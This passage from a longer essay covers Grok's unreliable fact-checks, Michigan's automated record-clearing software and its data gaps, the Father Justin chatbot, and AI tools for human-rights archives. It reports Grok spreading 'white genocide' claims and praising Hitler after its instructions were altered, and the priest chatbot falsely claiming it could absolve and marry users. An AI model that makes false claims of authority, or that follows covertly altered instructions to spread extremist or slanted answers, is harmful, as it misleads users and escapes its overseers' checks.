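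Grok's answers are only partly reliable. The economist Thomas Renault, with Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand, studied about 1.7 million requests on X for fact-checks from Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity. When the two bots assessed the same posts, their verdicts matched a little over half the time, and in about 14% of cases one rated a claim true and the other rated it false. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's verdicts matched those of professional fact-checkers about 55% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64% of the time. The Digital Forensic Research Lab, part of the Atlantic Council think tank, found worse results during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. Grok gave contradictory answers, sometimes within minutes, about whether a fake video of a bombed airport was real.

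An episode in 2025 had more to do with control of a chatbot than with its accuracy. On 14 May, xAI's Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said that someone, whom it did not name, had changed the bot's instructions without authorisation, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish the instructions, prevent employees from changing them without review and have staff monitor the answers around the clock.

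In July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI apologised and traced the behaviour to an update that had been active for 16 hours. The update had reintroduced old instructions that told Grok to be blunt, not to worry about offending politically correct people, and to match the tone of the post it was answering. As a result, Grok repeated some users' extremism. xAI said the fault was separate from the underlying language model, and removed the instructions.

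Both accounts come from the company that controlled the bot, and outsiders could not check them fully. If they are right, Kieffaber's doubt that anyone could rig a language model is mistaken, because a few sentences of instructions changed Grok's answers across the whole network.

Publishing the instructions is useful, but xAI was already doing so by July, and it did not prevent the second failure. Readers can only inspect the text that a company chooses to publish, and xAI traced the July fault to code elsewhere in the system. People noticed both changes quickly because Grok answered in public and the answers were outrageous. If a controller had made it slightly more favourable to landlords, or to one side in a border dispute, each reply might have looked reasonable by itself, and users would have needed thousands of replies to detect the change.

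## Cases in which machines cleared records or granted absolution

Most automated systems in courts and public offices help decide what someone did or owes. A few deal with how a wrong is treated afterwards. Software in several American states hides old convictions without requiring a request, a chatbot presented as a priest pronounced absolution in 2024, and human rights investigators use AI on the archives of wars and dictatorships. In each case, it matters who decided to treat the wrong as settled and how much the machine contributed.

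### How Michigan clears old convictions

About one in three American adults has a criminal record, and most employers check for one. Every state lets people apply to clear some records, but the process is complicated and many people have never heard of it. Chien (2025) estimates in *Clean Slate, Dirty Data* that 20 to 30 million Americans have records they could clear under existing law. "Clean slate" laws remove the need to apply.

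Michigan's legislature passed such a law in 2020, and automatic clearing began in April 2023. The State of Michigan's *Michigan Clean Slate* sets out the rules. A misdemeanour (a less serious crime) qualifies seven years after sentencing, and a felony ten years after sentencing or release from prison, whichever is later. The law automatically clears at most two felonies and four of the more serious misdemeanours per person. It excludes some crimes, including assaults, human trafficking and all crimes punishable by ten years or more in prison. A pending charge, or a new conviction during the waiting period, also keeps felonies and the more serious misdemeanours on the record.

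A program called the Rules Engine applies these conditions. According to Detroit Future City's *Michigan's Automatic Expungement Program Assessment* (2025), the program scans the state police database every day, reads the legal code attached to each conviction and determines whether the waiting period is over. For felonies, it also checks the prison department's records. It then hides the eligible convictions from the public and sends the courts a list. *Michigan Clean Slate* (2023), a set of slides on the law, says this requires no court order. Police can still see the convictions.

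Suppose a judge sentenced a woman in May 2018 for driving on a suspended licence. If she has stayed out of trouble, the program clears her conviction in May 2025, and she may never find out.

| Michigan's automatic clearing by early 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Misdemeanour convictions cleared | 1,345,171 |
| Felony convictions cleared | 153,034 |
| People with at least one conviction cleared | 953,346 |
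| People left with no convictions on their record | 292,910 |
| Convictions with no legal code in the database | 234,515 |
| Felonies waiting for staff to check them by hand | About 64,000 |

Bridge Michigan reported that the total had risen to nearly 1.6 million convictions by April 2026. The program therefore cleared most of these convictions in its first two years, and they had become eligible long before.

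The missing codes are the most serious fault. The program skips any conviction without a code, even an eligible one, and a newer conviction without a code also stops it from clearing older ones. In 2024 a free legal service run by the city of Detroit resolved 1,364 eligible convictions and had to seek missing codes for 224 of them. The people it served had asked for help, so the rate of missing codes among everyone else could be quite different. The state does not tell people whether the program has cleared their convictions, and checking online costs $10.

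This is a real but milder version of the invented case in which a machine treated a missing deed as proof of no title. Under the program, people whose courts kept bad files receive less mercy, though nobody seems to have decided that they deserve less.

The opposite error, clearing someone who does not qualify, is harder to measure, and Chien's method could not detect it. The Michigan program's decisions are not final, because courts must reinstate any conviction that the program cleared by mistake. They must also reinstate a conviction if the person has made no good-faith effort to pay the victim court-ordered compensation.

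### Whether clearing records helps

Chien examined thousands of commercial background checks for cases that had ended without a conviction and by law should no longer have appeared. On average, about 2% of the checks still showed one. The Clean Slate Initiative's *New Research Demonstrates How Automated Sealing Laws are Living up to Their* describes this as 98% of the restricted records staying hidden. The Initiative campaigns for these laws and funded the audit.

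The share of checks that wrongly show a record can be much lower than the share of restricted records that still appear. If 6 of every 100 people checked have a restricted record and 2 of those records still appear, only 2% of checks are wrong, but a third of the restricted records are visible. Chien also compared checks from before and after the rules changed, which suggested that states had cleared around two-thirds or more of eligible records. This share is a better measure of how well the software works, though it may slightly understate the states' success because some records Chien counted as eligible may not have qualified.

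Pennsylvania, which started first, has the best evidence on how clearing records affects people. The state sealed over 34 million cases in the first year (Pennsylvania Courts, *Over 34 million cases sealed from public view under Pennsylvania’s Clean Slate*, 2020). *Can you Erase the Mark of a Criminal Record?* (Agan, Garin and colleagues, 2024) used tax records to test whether people aged 18 to 25 who had faced charges but had no convictions found more work after sealing. The first round of sealing left out anyone who owed court fines or fees, so the researchers could compare those people with others whose records the state had sealed.

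The researchers found that sealing the records had no detectable effect on employment. This result is less certain because the sealing happened around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and it doesn't cover people with convictions. But they also studied rules that require background-check companies to drop some old records after seven years, and those did not raise employment either.

The exception was work through online platforms, mostly driving for ride-hailing apps, which rose by 0.4 percentage points at the seven-year mark, from a base of 0.3%. The platforms check criminal records but pay little attention to job histories. Agan and colleagues suspect that a charge does its damage early, by leaving gaps in people's work history that remain after the record is cleared.

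An earlier Michigan study, which Detroit Future City cites, looks much more encouraging. People who cleared their records were 13% more likely to have a job within a year, and their wages were 23% higher. But those people had applied, and may already have been looking for a better job. *Labor Market Impacts of Reducing Felony Convictions* (Agan, Garin and colleagues, 2023) supports this explanation with evidence from California, where the authorities reduced many old felonies to misdemeanours. People who had probably asked for the change did better at work, while those who had not asked did no better, even if the researchers told them about it.

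Some people want a clean record for reasons other than work. Kamau Sandiford, who works for a Michigan reform group, told Bridge Michigan about people in their sixties and seventies who want to die knowing that they are no longer felons. They want something close to absolution. The software can clear their records, but that can't comfort them if nobody tells them it has happened.

### Laws without software

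Legislatures decided to clear these records, sometimes years before any software could do it. Louisiana passed its law in 2023. Three years later, according to The Lens' *Louisiana has waited three years for computer update to move the state* (2026), the state still had not properly linked its court and police computers, so people had to keep applying. One of them, Izell Mayes, joined a long queue at a legal clinic in New Orleans more than ten years after finishing a short sentence. He had lost several jobs and the chance to drive for a ride-hailing company because of his record.

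New Jersey has waited even longer for its system. R Street Institute's *New Jersey Promised a Clean Slate Seven Years Ago* (2026) attributes the delay to a 2019 law that set no deadline and made no agency responsible for building the system. A bill now before the legislature would have the courts' central office list eligible records every month and give judges 30 days to sign and enter the orders, whose content the law would already have settled.

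When the software works, it clears records much faster. Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Announces 64,000 Cases Cleared in Clean Slate Automation* (2026) reports that the state's first automated batch was more than three times as large as all the clean slate cases it had processed in 2025. Connecticut blamed ageing computers and inaccurate data for months of delay. Ingram's *After delays, CT clears Clean Slate criminal erasure backlog* (2026) reported in July that the state had finally erased the records of all 170,000 eligible people.

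A legislature can also close cases in bulk without such a program, as Britain's Parliament did with the Horizon convictions. But automation has changed the procedure as well as the speed. Under Michigan's old process, according to The Exponent's *Jackson County officials vexed by Clean Slate law*, victims of some crimes had a say and courts could refuse an application. When automatic clearing began, the state sent Jackson County officials a list of 96,500 convictions, too many for any court to have held hearings on them all.

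In Michigan, victims can still ask a court to reinstate a conviction over unpaid compensation, but they may not know that the program has cleared it, because the daily list goes to the courts and not to them. The legislature gave up judging each case individually so that it could reach people who would never have applied. That may well have been a good trade-off for minor offences. The legislature was entitled to make that trade-off, since sealing a record changes who can see it and leaves victims free to forgive or not.

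### Father Justin

Catholic Answers, an American organisation that explains and defends Catholic teaching, launched a chatbot called Father Justin on 23 April 2024. The app showed a bearded man in clerical dress, with the Italian town of Assisi behind him, and used a language model to generate the answers. The organisation said that the app was no substitute for talking to a priest and that users would not mistake it for a human.

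OSV News, a Catholic news service, asked the chatbot whether it could forgive sins. It replied that as a Catholic priest it had the authority to administer confession, a power that Christ had given to the Apostles. When the reporter asked whether it could hear a confession and give absolution, it declined, because the sacrament "requires a personal encounter". But Katie Conrad, an English professor in Kansas, wrote that she had got it to claim that a living bishop had ordained it, and that it could absolve her and marry her.

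*Avatar priest ‘unfrocked’ after online blunders* (Church Times, 2024) reports that a journalist from the Catholic website The Pillar went through a simulated confession with a chatbot and received absolution and a penance. The chatbot also said that a baby could be baptised with Gatorade, a sports drink, in an emergency.

Many users objected to presenting an AI character as a priest. Gloria Purvis, a Catholic author who has worked in programming, blamed poor testing, although Catholic Answers said it had tested the app for six months. The organisation's president, Christopher Check, replied the day after the launch that his colleagues had chosen a priest to convey knowledge and authority, and out of respect for the clergy. He said they would now replace him with a lay character called simply Justin, but would not say he had been laicized, because he had never been a real priest.

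No one with authority to absolve had decided anything in this case. Catholic Answers could not ordain a priest, so it could not give its software the power to absolve. Better testing would have met Purvis's criticism, but the chatbot still could not have absolved anyone. A version that made no mistakes would have given every user the answer this one gave OSV News when asked directly, that it could not grant absolution.

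The case is weak evidence about how people would respond to a machine's absolution, because the people known to have received it were testing what the chatbot would say. A sincere user might have felt real relief, though the Church would still not have recognized the absolution. The objection also depends on Catholic teaching about ordination. In a tradition where people confess directly to God and need no minister to absolve them, a chatbot that pronounced forgiveness would not be usurping a priest's office, so its critics would need a different argument.

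### AI and the record of mass wrongs

The AI tools used after wars and dictatorships do more modest work. Forgione and Mahadinah, writing for the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog in July 2026, describe how investigators use AI to search scattered archives, compare records and reconstruct incidents from photographs, video and maps. Using software for the first sorting can also spare staff from viewing some of the worst material. Other tools help the public use the results. Colombia's truth commission has a chatbot, and the Chilean project Nuestra MemorIA uses AI in its archives.

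These tools could help establish what happened in an atrocity, which courts often struggle to do. Murphy points out that witnesses who never learned to read a map may be unable to give the locations and distances a court asks for. Amnesty International worked with survivors of Saydnaya, a Syrian detention centre, to build an architectural model of the centre. Prosecutors at the International Criminal Court combined satellite images, photographs and video to show the destruction of cultural sites in Timbuktu.

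The tools can also do harm. Forgione and Mahadinah warn, for example, that AI reconstructions of missing people's faces may shock their families, even though the features are partly guesswork. They also warn that testimony about sexual violence might reach the police without the victim's consent. Murphy adds that an app for reporting abuses is useless to people without internet access, who may be the same people the conflict had already marginalized.

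Forgione and Mahadinah want people to keep control throughout, partly because they think AI cannot convey empathy or make culturally sensitive decisions. That argument may weaken as the technology improves. Their stronger point is that public memory requires a society to confront its past and argue about who was responsible. The public could ignore even a flawless history of a massacre written by a machine.

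*Artificial Intelligence, Digital Tools and Forgiveness*, a briefing from the peacebuilding organisation Salam Institute, makes a similar distinction. It accepts AI for translation, recording testimony and helping mediators, but concludes that forgiveness is "not a status that a technology can certify". This conclusion is slightly stronger than it needs to be, because the Institute defines forgiveness as a voluntary change in someone's feelings and attitudes, and a machine might one day recognise such a change, as a close friend can. Recognising the change would still be different from bringing it about on someone's behalf. The briefing also reports that there is no well-established AI method for helping one person forgive another.

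A more ambitious project in Colombia uses AI to critique the courts. Murphy describes the "false positives" scandal, in which Colombian security forces killed civilians and dressed the bodies as guerrillas. The government at first denied killing any civilians, then blamed a few bad agents. In *Algorithmic Reparation*, Camacho Celis compares how different courts wrote and spoke about these killings. She used 280 rulings by ordinary courts from 2002 to 2008, and written decisions and hearing transcripts from the Special Jurisdiction for Peace, a tribunal created under Colombia's peace agreement with the FARC rebels.

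Camacho Celis's system builds a reference from victims' accounts and the standards of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, then scores each text by how far its language is from that reference. One way to measure this distance is to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists, and measure the angle between the lists. The ordinary courts' rulings scored far from the reference, which she attributes to technical euphemisms and the passive voice. The peace tribunal's texts scored closer, especially those from its oral hearings.

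The result is plausible, but the score probably measures style as well as justice. Speech at a hearing sounds more like victims telling their stories than a written ruling does, whatever the judge concludes. A court could also raise its score by using warmer language while still refusing to compensate anyone. The method seems most useful for finding rulings that a person should reread. In the village, it might show that old judgments called the seizure a "resettlement", and the descendants could then ask the state to correct the record.

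Camacho Celis hopes that such tools can themselves be a form of reparation. Exposing the courts' euphemisms may matter a great deal to families who spent years hearing that their sons were guerrillas. But the researcher chose the victims' accounts as the standard, and only the state can withdraw what its courts said.

### How well the cases fit the claim about standing

On the view set out earlier, a pardon or amnesty needs public authority, and usually only the victim has standing to forgive. Both cases are consistent with this view. Michigan's program acts under a statute, so clearing a record changes a person's legal position, while Father Justin's absolution had no effect in the Church's view. But comparing the two systems proves little, because they differ in so many other ways. Michigan's program applies fixed rules to a database, whereas Father Justin was a language model that contradicted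 itself about its own powers.

Suppose a hobbyist obtained a copy of Michigan's police database and ran an identical Rules Engine at home. It would select the same convictions as the state's program, but they would all still stand. Since the two programs are equally accurate, the hobbyist's must lack the authority to clear records.

In none of these cases did a machine have real authority to choose whose record to clear or whom to absolve. The clean slate programs can clear records but have almost no discretion over which ones, and Michigan's law excludes assaults and other crimes whose victims are most likely to want a say. We know about Father Justin because journalists tested it and it failed in public, whereas a chatbot that privately told a user that God forgave him would probably never make the news.
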